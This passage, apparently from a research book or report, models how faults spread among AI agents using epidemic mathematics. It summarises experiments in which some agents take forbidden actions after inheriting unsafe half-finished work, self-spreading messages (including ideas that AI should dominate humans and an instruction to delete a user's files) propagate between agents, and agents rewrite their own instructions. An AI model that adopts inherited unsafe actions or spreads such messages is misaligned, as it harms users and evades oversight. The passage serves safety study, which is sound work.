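
Wu and colleagues' matrix has the same form as the one for schools, so any difference in behavior must come from the values its entries take for real agents. The researchers measured one of those values, or something close to it.

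### A test of adoption

Wu and colleagues' benchmark, RogueHandoff-20, consists of 20 simulated workplace tasks, such as handling refunds, processing medical email and managing training data. In each task, the agent can inspect the situation, do the job safely or take one forbidden action. They ran every task under three conditions, giving the agent a legitimate request, a direct request for the forbidden action, or an instruction to continue half-finished work that was already heading towards that action. The half-finished work came from a version of the model Qwen-27B with weakened refusals. Scores were based on a protected log of the agent's actions rather than the agent's own account of them.

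The table shows the share of tasks in which the agent carried out the forbidden action, for the four model routes that could take the inherited work in its original format. A model route is a model accessed through a particular provider. The last column is 1/q, the number of recipients per infected agent at which R would reach 1 if the inherited-work rate were the true adoption probability.

| Route | Normal task | Direct request | Inherited work | Recipients needed for R = 1 |
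|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% | 1.05 |
| deepseek-v4-flash | 5% | 40% | 85% | 1.18 |
| glm-5.3-ioa | 0% | 20% | 55% | 1.82 |
| glm-5.3-flash-ioa | 0% | 10% | 40% | 2.50 |

The gap between the normal and inherited columns resembles the one Vaid found between spontaneous and copied cheating. As the middle column shows, Qwen would do nearly all of these things for anyone who asked, so its 95% is little evidence of contagion. The two GLM routes refused most direct requests but were far more likely to carry on with the same action when they inherited it as work in progress. Testing only how they respond to harmful requests would have overstated their resistance to spread.

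The adoption rate between real agents could be lower or higher than these percentages, so it would be a mistake to put them straight into R = dq. It could be lower because the researchers constructed the exposure and presented the unsafe work as the agent's own preceding history, which may be more persuasive than a message from a colleague. It could also be higher, because the log records only forbidden actions that took effect. An agent that only passed the plan along would count as harmless here, although it is infected in the model.

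The normal column is weak evidence as well. Each route ran each task once per condition, and zero harmful outcomes in 20 is compatible with a true rate as high as 13.9%. The absence of harm also doesn't show that an agent recovered. When Wu and colleagues passed on only the first quarter, half or three-quarters of the unsafe work, DeepSeek did no harm in any of 60 runs, but it never completed the task safely either. Of those runs, 22 timed out and 38 ended unresolved.

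Above all, the test covers only one hop. No agent passed anything on to a third, so the researchers observed no cascade and could not estimate d or γ. They acknowledge that R has to come from measurements in a running deployment.

### What steady seeding does

The school model starts with a few seed cases and tracks how they spread. In an agent deployment, new seed cases keep arriving, which changes how the number of infected agents depends on the contact rate.

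Let s be the number of agents that become infected per unit of time without having caught the fault from another agent. As before, the unit of time is the average length of an infection, so the recovery rate is 1. While infected agents are a small part of the population,

dI/dt = s + RI − I

If R is below 1, the number of infected agents settles where gains and losses balance:

I = s/(1 − R)

At that level, contact produces RI new infections per unit of time. Total new infections must equal the number of recoveries, which is I, so the share due to contact is RI/I = R. Counting by generations gives the same answer, because each seed leads to R + R² + … further infections out of a total of 1 + R + R² + ….

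| R | Infected agents at any moment | Share of infections due to contact | Fall in infected agents if contact drops by a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 × s | 10% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 2 × s | 50% | 9% |
| 0.9 | 10 × s | 90% | 47% |
| 0.99 | 100 × s | 99% | 91% |

The number of infected agents rises noticeably even at low R and then climbs more and more steeply, with no flat region followed by a jump. Raising R from zero to half its threshold doubles the number of infected agents, whereas in the school example, raising the contact rate from zero to half the crossover value added 11% to the cases. An operator at R = 0.1 has little to gain from restricting what agents read and would do better to reduce errors at the source. At R = 0.9, even a modest restriction reduces the number of infected agents by almost half.

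Epidemiologists use the same identity in reverse, estimating R from the share of cases that came from abroad. *Monitoring progress towards the elimination of measles in Iran* reports that 21% of cases from 2014 to 2016 were imported, which puts R at 0.79. A separate estimate from the sizes of the outbreaks was 0.83. R can also be much lower. *A sticky situation* describes an analysis of 30 countries that have eliminated malaria, which found 249,250 imported cases, only 4,993 locally acquired cases, and an average R of about 0.04. Almost all malaria cases in those countries come from seeding, and they continue as long as travelers bring the disease in. In a deployment with almost no contact between agents, almost all faults would likewise come from seeding and would continue as long as the seeding did.

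The identity requires a steady rate of seeds. *Effective Measure of Endogeneity for the Autoregressive Conditional Duration Point Processes* (2013) derives it for processes in which one event can trigger others, assuming a constant background rate of untriggered events. If many agents read the same bad page one morning, most infections that morning will be seeds and most that afternoon will come from contact, so a count over a few hours could give almost any value for R.

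The formula also gives too high a value near R = 1, because it ignores that some recipients already have the fault. Suppose a deployment has 10,000 agents without lasting immunity, and seeding infects 0.1% of the clean ones, or about 10 agents, per unit of time.

| R | Infected agents, simple formula | Infected agents, allowing for recipients already infected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 92 |
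| 0.99 | 1,000 | 267 |
| 1.1 | no limit | 992 |
| 1.2 | no limit | 1,707 |

At R = 0.99, only 2.7% of the agents are infected, but this is enough to lower the number of infections per infected agent to 0.96, and 1/(1 − R) is very sensitive to small changes in R near 1. Nothing sudden happens at R = 1 because seeding blurs the invasion threshold, which becomes sharper as seeds become rarer.

With several groups, the same matrix inverse gives both the steady level and the size of a cascade. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) describes the spread of unsupported claims with an equation of this type, where each agent's level of hallucination in the next round is a weighted sum of the other agents' current levels plus a term for new errors. The critical boundary is again where the largest eigenvalue equals 1. With more than one group, the share of infections due to contact is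 only approximately R. In the team of coders and reviewers with R = 0.55, the share is 60% if all seeds land among the coders and 48% if all land among the reviewers.

### Which school regime fits which deployment

The calculation so far takes the outside source as constant. If a false claim is spreading among people or agents elsewhere, the seeds that reach a deployment grow along with it. Suppose they grow by a factor λ per generation, regardless of what the deployment does. The equation becomes

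dI/dt = s·e^((λ−1)t) + RI − I

and once the infected agents grow at the same pace as the seeds, their number is

I = s·e^((λ−1)t)/(λ − R)

λ replaces the 1 in the earlier formula. With steady seeding, λ is 1, so the critical value is R = 1. If the source grows by itself, the critical value is R = λ, the point where the agents' own transmission overtakes growth outside. This is the same crossover as in the school model, with R in place of a₁₁ and λ in place of a₂₂.

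Gandolfi and colleagues' three regimes therefore correspond to three kinds of deployment, depending on what the outside does with the fault.

| Deployment | Outside source | School regime | Critical value for transmission within the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents that read an open network where a claim is already taking off | Grows by itself | Growing outbreak | The outside reproduction number, above 1 |
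| Agents that publish to places where others pick up their claims and feed them back | Would fade by itself, but returns infections | Lockdown | Somewhat below 1 |
| A closed team that reads web pages and makes its own mistakes | Only seeds | Outside population vaccinated | 1 |

The middle case has the strictest requirement because infections leave the group and come back. Suppose an infected agent infects 0.5 outsiders on average, and each infected outsider infects 0.5 other outsiders and 0.2 agents in the group. One infected agent then leads to 0.5/(1 − 0.5) = 1 infection outside the group, which leads to 0.2 new infections inside it. Each infected agent therefore has to directly infect fewer than 0.8 others in the group on average, rather than fewer than 1.

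A team working in its own repository mostly fits the last row. Only the first row has the crossover, and even there an operator may not benefit from the flat stretch below it. That stretch appears in the school model because the total includes everyone outside the school, who make up most of the cases. The number of infected agents alone is proportional to 1/(λ − R), which increases as soon as R rises above 0. With λ = 1.6, as in the school example, raising R from 0 to 0.8 doubles the number of infected agents, just as it doubled the number of infected students relative to everyone else. An operator responsible only for their own agents should therefore expect contact to have a gradual effect in all three cases.

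A deployment can also move from one row to another. A claim that spreads quickly on an open network will eventually run out of new readers or be corrected, and the critical value then drops from λ towards 1. Agents with R = 1.3 add comparatively little while the claim grows by a factor of 1.6 outside, but they can keep it going by themselves once it has stopped spreading there.

### A flaw in a shared model

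Several agents can have the same fault without reading each other's work. A thousand agents running on one AI model share the flaws left by its training, and any two that meet the same question may make the same mistake. Such a flaw seeds infections, possibly a great many at once, but is not itself an infection in the sense used here, because it is in the weights. These seeds share a cause, whereas the formula for P above assumes that seeds are independent.

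The independence assumption fails badly when agents answer the same question. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.5 million answers from 15 open-weight models to 529 questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. They used answers the agents gave before any communication. Across questions, the errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, and those in two answers from different models 0.591. A standard formula converts a correlation ρ among N agents into an equivalent number of independent ones:

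N_eff = N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Thirty agents running on one model count as 1.1 independent agents, and thirty on different models count as about 1.65. These figures come from fairly small models answering unusually vague questions, but *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) also reports correlations of 0.53 to 0.97 between repeated samples of one model on reasoning tasks with definite answers.

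Models from different companies share many errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined cases where two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong. On a leaderboard with 71 models, the two gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer, and between more accurate models even when their developers differed. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

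The pattern holds among frontier models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) studies AI models that judge other models' answers, and finds an error correlation of 0.42 between frontier judges from different providers, against 0.40 among Google's Gemini models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that all 67 models, from 21 providers, missed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems. This is more than twice the number predicted from correlations between pairs of models, so pairwise figures can understate the risk that a whole population fails together.

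Researchers disagree about how much of this happens because some questions are hard. Kohli attributes only 7% of the panel's shortfall to difficulty in the main dataset. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), which tests how well agents read their teammates in the card game Hanabi and other tasks, attributes most of the association between errors to difficulty. A statistical model that includes only how hard each teammate is to read and how accurate each AI model is already predicts 3.8 to 11.2 times as many joint errors as would occur if errors were independent. The two studies measure difficulty differently. Kohli measured it by how much human annotators disagreed, so a question that is easy for people but hard for every AI model counts as a shared flaw. The distinction matters little for the spread of faults, because either way the same error appears in many agents that had no contact.

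Correlated errors change the pattern of outbreaks. Suppose 1,000 agents do the same task without reading each other's work, and each has a 1% chance of making a particular error. If the errors are independent, about 10 agents make it each time. If the errors come entirely from one shared flaw that some inputs trigger, then on average no agent makes the error in 99 tasks out of 100, and all 1,000 make it in the other one. In both cases the average is 10 and R is zero. The formula s/(1 − R) still gives the right long-run average, but someone who saw a thousand agents fail together could easily mistake it for an epidemic. Agents working on different subtasks are less exposed to this, because the correlations above are for agents facing the same question.

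The usual remedies do little against a shared flaw. Cutting contact prevents only the infections that come from contact, and a reset agent will make the same mistake when it gets the same question again. More discussion may not help either. When Fortuna and Bertalanič let their agents debate for three rounds, the variation in answers within a team fell by 93%, but the team's shared error barely changed.

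Mixing models is the obvious alternative, and its benefit so far looks modest. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, chose groups of five models by how differently they construct their responses. Under majority vote, these groups gave about one in ten fewer wrong answers than groups of similar ability. Choosing by model family is less reliable. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why with a formula for the chance that two models both accept a false claim, where p₁ and p₂ are their separate chances of accepting it and ρ is the correlation of their errors:

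p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Only the second term depends on ρ. Gorbett and colleagues used simple classifiers to read the models' verdicts from their internal activations. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both models accepted false claims fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that rate rose slightly.

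Shared errors can also slow recovery, because an agent reviewing another's work can correct a mistake only if it notices it. If a coder and a reviewer each accept 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, the reviewer catches 80% of the false claims the coder accepted. With a correlation of 0.36, it catches 51%. If review is the only way infections end, and recovery slows in proportion, an R of 0.7 with independent errors rises to about 1.1. With a correlation of 0.26 and equally accurate reviewers, R would be about 0.95. A small change in how often two models are wrong together can therefore decide whether a fault dies out, if the deployment is close to the threshold.

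## How the message budget changes the effect of extra links

When a deployment is close to the threshold, the number of colleagues each agent exchanges work with could also decide whether a fault dies out. A link is any channel that carries one agent's output to another, and the effect of adding one depends on how agents share their work. If an agent posts its results where the whole team reads them, each new team member is one more reader, so an infected agent causes more exposures. If it writes to colleagues one at a time and can send only a limited number of messages, a new colleague gets messages that would otherwise have gone to someone else. An infected agent then spreads the same number of exposures over more recipients, so the extra link does not raise the contact rate.

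### Density and frequency

Epidemiologists draw the same distinction. In *Compartmental Epidemiological Models*, Barz, Furlanetto and Sasse (2026) call transmission density-dependent if people have more contacts when the population is more crowded, as with influenza or measles. They call it frequency-dependent if each person's number of contacts doesn't depend on population size, as with sexually transmitted diseases. In a fixed area, new infections occur at a rate proportional to SI in the first case and to SI/N in the second, so doubling the population doubles R under density dependence and leaves it unchanged under frequency dependence.

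The one-population equations given earlier contain SI/N, so they are frequency-dependent. Modelers often use this form for childhood infections too. *Spatio-Temporal Analysis of Surveillance Data* (2017) explains that this is because children mostly catch these diseases in the classroom, and a classroom is about the same size in a city as in a small town.

In an agent deployment, R can grow with the number of agents or stay constant, depending on who reads each post. Suppose an infected agent posts one message before it recovers, and q is 0.1. If everyone reads every post, R is 0.9 with 10 agents and 9.9 with 100. If the agents work in separate teams of five, R is 0.4 with any number of teams. Barz and colleagues point out that the two forms are equivalent when N is fixed, so an operator who has run only one size of deployment can't tell from the infection counts which one applies.

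### Following one claim through a network

In *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, Niu, Shu and Zhao work out the consequences for agents. Their model follows a single checkable false claim. A susceptible agent does not have the claim in its context. An exposed agent has received it but not used it, an infected agent asserts it or passes it on as true, and a corrected agent has rejected it and still has the evidence against it.

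An exposed agent adopts the claim at rate σ and rejects it at rate ν, so it ends up adopting with probability σ/(σ + ν). Some agents may already have checked the claim before any colleague sent it. If susceptible agents do this at rate u, and corrected agents lose the correction at rate ω, a share ω/(u + ω) of the population is unprotected when the claim arrives. The adoption probability is then

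q = ω/(u + ω) × σ/(σ + ν)

If agents check as often as they lose corrections, half of them are protected at any moment, and q is half what it would be without checking.

The first budget rule fixes the exposure per link. Let τ be the average number of exposures that one link carries during one infection. An infected agent with k links causes kτ exposures, and a share q of them lead to adoption, so

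R = qτk

This holds if every agent has k links. If agents have different numbers of links, the largest eigenvalue of the network's adjacency matrix replaces k. For two-way links, this eigenvalue is at least the average number of links per agent.

Under the second rule, an infected agent has a fixed budget of b exposures and divides it equally among its recipients. Each link carries b/k, and the number of links cancels:

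R = q × (b/k) × k = qb

The result also holds when some agents have many more links than others, provided each has at least one recipient. While nearly all agents are clean, every infected agent leads to qb new infections, wherever it is in the network. Every column of the next-generation matrix therefore sums to qb, and the number of infected agents is multiplied by qb each generation.

Network scientists call this second rule the contact process, in which an infected node can reach at most one neighbor per time step. The review *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) explains that differences in the number of links matter less to the threshold under this rule. Numerical work in *The influence of the network topology on epidemic spreading* (2011) found that the contact process depends less on the shape of the network than a process in which infected nodes contact all their neighbors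 does.

A fixed budget suits people, whose time is limited, better than it suits agents, because any number of agents can read one post or file without extra work for its author. Fixed exposure per link is therefore probably the better assumption for shared channels and task records. The budget rule fits agents that consult one colleague at a time or can send only a limited number of messages. In an intermediate case where doubling the links raises total exposures by 40%, R also rises by 40%.

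### Accuracy against spread

If exposure per link is fixed, the safest network has no links, but agents exchange work because it improves their answers. Niu and colleagues quantify this benefit with a simple majority vote. Each agent forms its own opinion, which is right 65% of the time, and reads one opinion from each neighbor. If the opinions are independent, the majority of 5 opinions is right 76% of the time, the majority of 9 is right 83% of the time, and the majority of 17 is right just over 90% of the time. To reach 90%, an agent therefore needs 16 links, since its own opinion is one of the 17.

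The example has 32 agents and τ = 0.12, which puts the threshold at k = 1/(0.12q). The table assumes that all agents have the same number of links.

| q | R with 16 links each | Most links with R below 1 | Links that satisfy both requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 0.32 | 31 (all other agents) | 16 to 31 |
| 1/3 | 0.64 | 24 | 16 to 24 |
| 2/3 | 1.28 | 12 | none |

The network in the last row, where q is 2/3, would be feasible with a slightly lower accuracy target. With 12 links per agent, R is 0.96 and the vote is still right 87% of the time. The first few links provide most of the accuracy, while each further link raises R by the same amount.

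Correlated errors would make the trade-off harsher. At the correlations reported earlier for different models, 17 opinions may be worth only about two independent ones, and probably no number of links would bring accuracy to 90%. After the first few links, adding more would increase the spread of faults but hardly improve accuracy.

A bigger problem is that the calculation uses two inconsistent models of an agent. When it estimates accuracy, an agent weighs 17 opinions, so one false message would rarely change the outcome, but when it estimates spread, each exposure has the same chance of convincing the agent, no matter what else it has read. An agent that took a vote would be harder to convince the more neighbors it had, so q would fall as k rose, and R would rise more slowly than the formula implies.

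### Simulations and a six-agent experiment

Niu and colleagues ran 21,000 simulations with 32 agents, using 500 runs for each combination of budget rule, q and number of links. They counted a run as an outbreak if at least seven agents became infected.

| Budget rule | q | Links per agent | R | Runs with an outbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed exposure per link | 1/3 | 16 | 0.64 | 4.6% |
| Fixed exposure per link | 1/3 | 30 | 1.20 | 19.6% |
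| Fixed exposure per link | 2/3 | 16 | 1.28 | 26.6% |
| Fixed exposure per link | 2/3 | 30 | 2.40 | 58.4% |
| Fixed sender budget | 2/3 | 8 to 30 | 1.20 | 15.8% to 28.2% |

The simulated agents follow the model's rules, so the runs test the algebra rather than the behavior of real agents. In a population this small, outbreaks become steadily more common as R rises, with no sharp change at the threshold of R = 1, and a few occur well below it. R alone doesn't determine the chance of an outbreak. In the last row, R is 1.2 for every number of links, but the chance still varies by nearly a factor of two. One possible reason is that an agent with few recipients wastes part of its message budget on agents that have already received the claim.

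The experiment with real agents used six instances of xAI's grok-4.3 in three networks. Each agent was linked to two others in the first network, which formed a ring, to four in the second, and to all five in the third. Each task was an invented question with two possible answers. Every agent had a private source that gave the right answer, with a stated reliability that ranged from 74% to 90% across the agents. The researchers planted the wrong answer in one agent, and its neighbors received that answer labeled as 80% reliable.

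| Links per agent | Neighbors that adopted the claim, on average | Share of exposed neighbors that adopted it | Share of the other five agents ever infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 20% |
| 4 | 1.333 | 0.333 | 33% |
| 5 | 1.667 | 0.333 | 33% |

The two middle columns come from 36 tasks. The last column comes from the 12 of those tasks in which the researchers let the claim spread until it stopped.

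The number of adoptions rose in exact proportion to the number of links, as qτk predicts, but anyone who knew how grok-4.3 would choose between sources could have calculated the table from the set-up in advance. In all 420 decisions, the model followed the source with the higher stated reliability, and answered that it was unsure when the two were equal. Two of the six private sources, at 74% and 78%, had a lower stated reliability than the colleague's message, so a third of the exposed agents adopted the claim, which gives the constant 0.333.

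The experiment therefore confirms that extra links cause extra adoptions by exposing more agents. It does not estimate how easily errors spread in ordinary work, where the reader has to judge messages that come without reliability scores. Niu and colleagues acknowledge this limit and call the experiment a test of instruction-following. They also ran no condition with a fixed sender budget, so the prediction R = qb has not been tested even in this limited way.

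The last column shows another difference between the set-up and the equations. With four or five links, the planted agent infected more than one neighbor on average, but the claim soon stopped spreading because at most two of the six agents could be convinced. Repeating it to the others would have changed nothing. The claim reached every agent it could convince in the two denser networks, but in the ring some of those agents could be reached only through others that had rejected it.

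### Sparse and dense teams

Experiments with less scripted agents have found mixed effects from extra links. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, gave a team of six GPT-3.5 agents exam questions from the MMLU benchmark. They took 500 questions that the team had answered correctly, forced one agent to give a wrong answer, and recorded how often the team's final answer became wrong. Then they removed links at random from a fully connected network until only a chain was left. This lowered their score for the error's effect by up to 19%. The score gives less weight to agents with many links, so the difference in how often answers became wrong was probably larger.

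Links also spread correct answers. In a second test, Shen and colleagues took 500 questions that the team of agents had got wrong and gave one agent the right answer. The score for the effect of this answer was 10.5% higher in the fully connected network than in the chain. Accuracy on MMLU was highest at a medium density, where the agents could use correct answers without too much exposure to wrong ones.

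Their later results with GPT-4o support this only in part. On MMLU, the differences were small, with a random network at 84.3%, the chain at 83.0% and the fully connected network at 82.4%. On school mathematics problems, the chain scored 88.3% and the random network 86.9%, but the fully connected network scored 80.1%, below the 82.3% of a single agent. Every link in these teams delivered the sender's whole response, so each extra link increased exposure.

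Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *NetSafe*, measured the damage from an agent that gave false answers throughout. The other five agents, running on GPT-4o-mini, read their neighbors' answers and revised their own over ten rounds. The table shows the five agents' final accuracy. They began at 93% to 95% on the factual statements and about 87% on the mathematics problems.

| Network | Factual statements | Mathematics problems |
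|---|---|---|
| Chain | 84.2% | 83.7% |
| Ring | 78.2% | 83.9% |
| Binary tree | 75.0% | 83.0% |
| Star | 66.8% | 84.8% |
| Fully connected | 80.4% | 85.8% |

The results on facts don't fit well with Yu and colleagues' conclusion that less connected networks are safer. The fully connected network came second despite having the most links, and the chain and the binary tree finished nine points apart although both have five links. On mathematics, the fully connected network did best. A likely explanation is that links from clean agents help dilute the false answer. In the fully connected network, every agent reads the faulty one, but also four others that usually disagree with it. The number of links alone is therefore a poor predictor of how far a fault will spread, and the position of the faulty agent probably matters too.

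*Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a survey, describes chains as prone to error propagation, whereas Shen and colleagues found them the most resistant. Both can be true. Each agent in a chain has only one successor, so R is at most q and a fault can never grow. But if q is 0.9, an error by the first of six agents has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of reaching the last one, which is a serious risk if that agent writes the final answer. Shen and colleagues averaged over all positions, including those near the end, where an error affects few other agents.

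More recent work on debate, in which agents answer a question and then revise their answers after reading each other's, mostly favors fewer links because they require less computation. *Dynamic Trust-Aware Sparse Communication Topology for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Consensus* (2026) summarizes earlier comparisons as showing that sparse networks maintain or even improve accuracy with less computation. How designers choose the links may not matter much. *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?* (2026) argues that sending messages to a few different agents at random is a strong alternative to elaborate selection methods. Both findings provide little evidence about q or R, since a team can reach the right answer while several of its members still have a wrong one.

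Messages can also use up tokens that agents need for reasoning. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared teams on six sets of tasks while holding the total number of reasoning tokens fixed. Teams in which everyone could message everyone succeeded 47.7% of the time, against 37.0% for agents with no contact and 46.6% for a single agent. Beyond three or four agents, communication used so much of the budget that little was left for each agent's reasoning. An agent with less room to reason may make more errors and check incoming claims less carefully, so under this kind of budget extra links could raise both seeding and q.

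Kim and colleagues also report that success levels off at about 0.39 messages per turn, but the evidence for this figure is weak. The figure comes from a curve fitted to only three ways of organizing a team. For the team structure with the fewest messages per turn, the curve gives a success rate of 33%, while the measured rate was 45%.

Their figures for "error amplification" estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause, not how far errors spread. The figures are 17.2 for agents with no contact, 7.8 for all-to-all teams and 4.4 for teams with a coordinator. Agents with no contact cannot infect each other, so spread cannot explain the first figure. The gap is much smaller in plain failure rates. Isolated agents failed 1.18 times as often as a single agent, and all-to-all teams failed 0.98 times as often.

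### Limits on reading

Even if agents can send messages without limit, each can read only as much text at once as fits in its model's context window. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (Liu, Kong and Pei, 2026) uses this limit to derive a cap on links. If the window holds W tokens and each message is m tokens long, an agent can read at most W/m messages together. With 100,000 tokens available for other agents' messages and 2,000 tokens per message, the cap is 50.

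The cap changes how R depends on the size of a team. Suppose each agent reads one message from every colleague during the time an infection lasts, up to the limit. Then

R = q × (k or W/m, whichever is smaller)

With q = 0.04 and the cap at 50, R reaches 1 at 25 colleagues and 2 at 50. It stays at 2 even if the team grows to 500, because each agent then reads messages from only a tenth of its colleagues. Transmission therefore changes from density-dependent to frequency-dependent once the number of colleagues exceeds the cap.

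A fixed reading budget removes the effect of extra links in general, just as a fixed sending budget does. Suppose every agent reads r messages while an infection lasts, divided equally among its sources. If a small share x of each agent's sources is infected, the agent reads rx infected messages and adopts the fault with probability of about qrx. The infected share therefore changes by a factor of about qr per generation on any network. The first generation can still be much larger if the fault starts in an agent that many others read.

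Designers can get around the cap by shortening messages. Halving their length lets an agent read messages from twice as many colleagues, so R can keep rising with team size. Liu and colleagues assume that shorter messages are less reliable, but they treat the loss as random noise that affects right and wrong answers equally. Summaries of real work may favor wrong answers. If a summary keeps a false conclusion but drops the reasoning behind it, the reader has less chance to notice the mistake. Shortening messages would then raise q as well as the number of contacts.

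A full window can also end an infection. Some systems delete the oldest text when the window overflows, which may remove the fault. Suppose the window holds only colleagues' messages, and each agent reads c messages per hour and has c readers per hour. A false message then stays in the window for W/(cm) hours, during which the agent has W/m readers. R is therefore qW/m, which does not depend on the contact rate, because an agent that reads more messages per hour also loses old ones sooner. With room for 50 messages, however, q would have to be below 0.02 for the fault to die out. An agent that repeats the claim in its own output or saves it in its notes would also keep it longer.

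## What makes an agent adopt or drop what it receives

Contact spreads a fault only if the agents that receive it adopt it and pass it on before they recover. Suppose an infected agent's output reaches three other agents before it recovers, so d = 3 in R = dq. If half of the recipients adopt the fault (q = 0.5), R is 1.5 and an outbreak can grow. If only a fifth do (q = 0.2), R is 0.6 and one infection leads to an average of 2.5 infections, including the first. The agents have the same amount of contact in both cases, but the number of recipients needed for R = 1 rises from two to five.

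### Ideas that agents pass on

Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, studied ideas that prompt an agent to spread them once it adopts them. In their first experiment, six coding agents worked on a shared project for 30 turns each. One had instructions to promote an idea and could only message its teammates. The other five had ordinary programming tasks. Afterwards a language model graded each agent's memory file, and an agent counted as infected only if its file clearly advocated the idea.

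Harmful ideas generally spread less well than benign ones. The idea that AI systems should dominate humans spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Advocacy for the welfare of AI systems, which the researchers class as benign, spread on all of these models except DeepSeek, whose agents never wrote it to memory.

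In a second arrangement, the instructed agent could reach only one teammate, which could reach the rest. Few agents adopted the idea, because that teammate usually failed to pass it on. The first arrangement is therefore weak evidence about R, since the instructed agent could have infected all five teammates by itself. In a next-generation matrix, the instructed agent would be a separate type that no other agent becomes, so the number of agents it infects would not affect the largest eigenvalue. The teammate's failure to pass the idea on may be partly an artifact, because the researchers had selected the wording of each idea for its spread in the first arrangement.

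Their second experiment comes closer to measuring R. An infected agent met a clean one for a single session of up to ten turns each. The researchers then wiped both agents' contexts, leaving only their files, and the infected agents met new clean ones. The researchers ran the same number of meetings at every hop, so the share of clean agents infected estimates p, the probability of infection per meeting. A message can spread if each infected agent meets more than 1/p others.

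The actions requested in this test's messages ranged from saving an advertisement in a text file to deleting a user's files. The infection rate dipped slightly at the second hop and then stayed roughly constant. The rate depended heavily on where an infected agent had stored the message. The last column is calculated from the others and leaves out meetings in which the infected agent never passed the message on.

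| Where the infected agent held the message | Meetings that led to infection | Infected agent failed to pass it on | Other agent failed to take it up | Adoption when passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent, in its instructions | 61% | 1% | 38% | 62% |
| Later agent, in its instructions | 55% | 23% | 22% | 71% |
| Later agent, in another file | 17% | 68% | 14% | 55% |

Where an agent stored the message affected whether it passed the message on more than whether its partners adopted it. An agent that had saved the message in an ordinary file usually didn't bring it up, but when it did, more than half of its partners adopted it. Of the agents infected later, 88% held the message in their instructions and 12% held it elsewhere, which gives an average p of 0.50. With three meetings per infected agent, R would be about 1.5. R would fall to about 0.5 if agents could not edit their own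 instructions and all infections therefore behaved like those in the last row.

Susceptibility varied considerably between models and did not track their general ability. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune. Even the first agent, which had the message in its instructions from the start, deleted it and warned its partner. Gemini 3.1 Pro was very resistant, although less so when its instructions were otherwise empty. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Claude Haiku 4.5, despite having resisted the harmful idea in the coding team. Haiku also resisted every harmful ideology but passed on all four action messages, including the one that deleted files. A low q for one kind of fault is therefore poor evidence that q will be low for another.

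Agents with no task and no defined role were the most susceptible. Having a task reduced the spread mainly because infected agents became absorbed in their project files and forgot to pass the message on. Agents were also more suspicious when they believed they were on a social network. In a local imitation of Moltbook, the researchers could not get a message to spread through posts alone. Moltbook's own records showed no clear success either, although several people or agents had tried.

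The simplest measure, a short paragraph in an agent's instructions warning it about self-spreading ideas, had the largest effect and gave near-total immunity. It still worked when the researchers selected new messages specifically to overcome it. In R = dq, the warning brings q close to zero, and no realistic amount of contact can make up for that. The warning may do much less against an ordinary error, such as a wrong figure in a report, because the error contains no request to pass it on that the agent could recognize.

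A message can also change as it spreads. In chains of ten hops, some ideologies faded while the infection rate stayed the same. For example, a message about American dominance turned into a concern for the computing infrastructure that agents run on. If a share s of infections preserve the original content, the reproduction number of that content is sR. With R = 1.5 and s = 0.6, this is 0.9, so the original idea dies out while altered versions continue to spread. An estimate of R therefore depends on how much a message can change and still count as the same fault.

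### Influence without open persuasion

An agent can influence another without stating the belief it passes on. The idea goes back to work on subliminal learning by Cloud and colleagues (2025), in which a model trained only on number sequences from a cat-loving model came to favor cats. That effect occurs in the model's weights. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar effect among agents that only exchange messages.

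In one experiment, researchers arranged six agents running on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in a chain and gave the first a bias toward naming a particular animal as its favorite. They discarded the few conversations that mentioned the animal, then asked every agent for its preference. For lions, the first agent gave the target answer 427 times as often as an agent without the bias or the conversation, averaged over ten versions of the test. The sixth agent still gave it 3.1 times as often. Conversations about random numbers also raised the rate, though by significantly less, so part of the increase came from merely having a conversation of this type.

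The excess over the normal rate fell by a factor of about 2.9 per hop on average. This factor measures how fast a bias weakened along a chain in which each agent had only one successor, so it is not a reproduction number, which would count infected agents. If each agent had four new readers and the bias weakened at the same rate, the total excess would grow with each generation even though each agent's own excess shrank. The threshold model fits this kind of influence poorly because it classes every agent as either infected or clean, while a bias varies in strength.

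A bias that fades along a chain may persist in a denser network, where agents receive it from several others and get it back from agents they have influenced. *Contagion Networks* (2026) reports that preferences for certain styles of answering, such as structured or evidence-based answers, weakened in a chain but cascaded when the same agents formed a fully connected network. The largest eigenvalue of the matrix of influences between agents was 1.39, and it was above 1 in all four runs.

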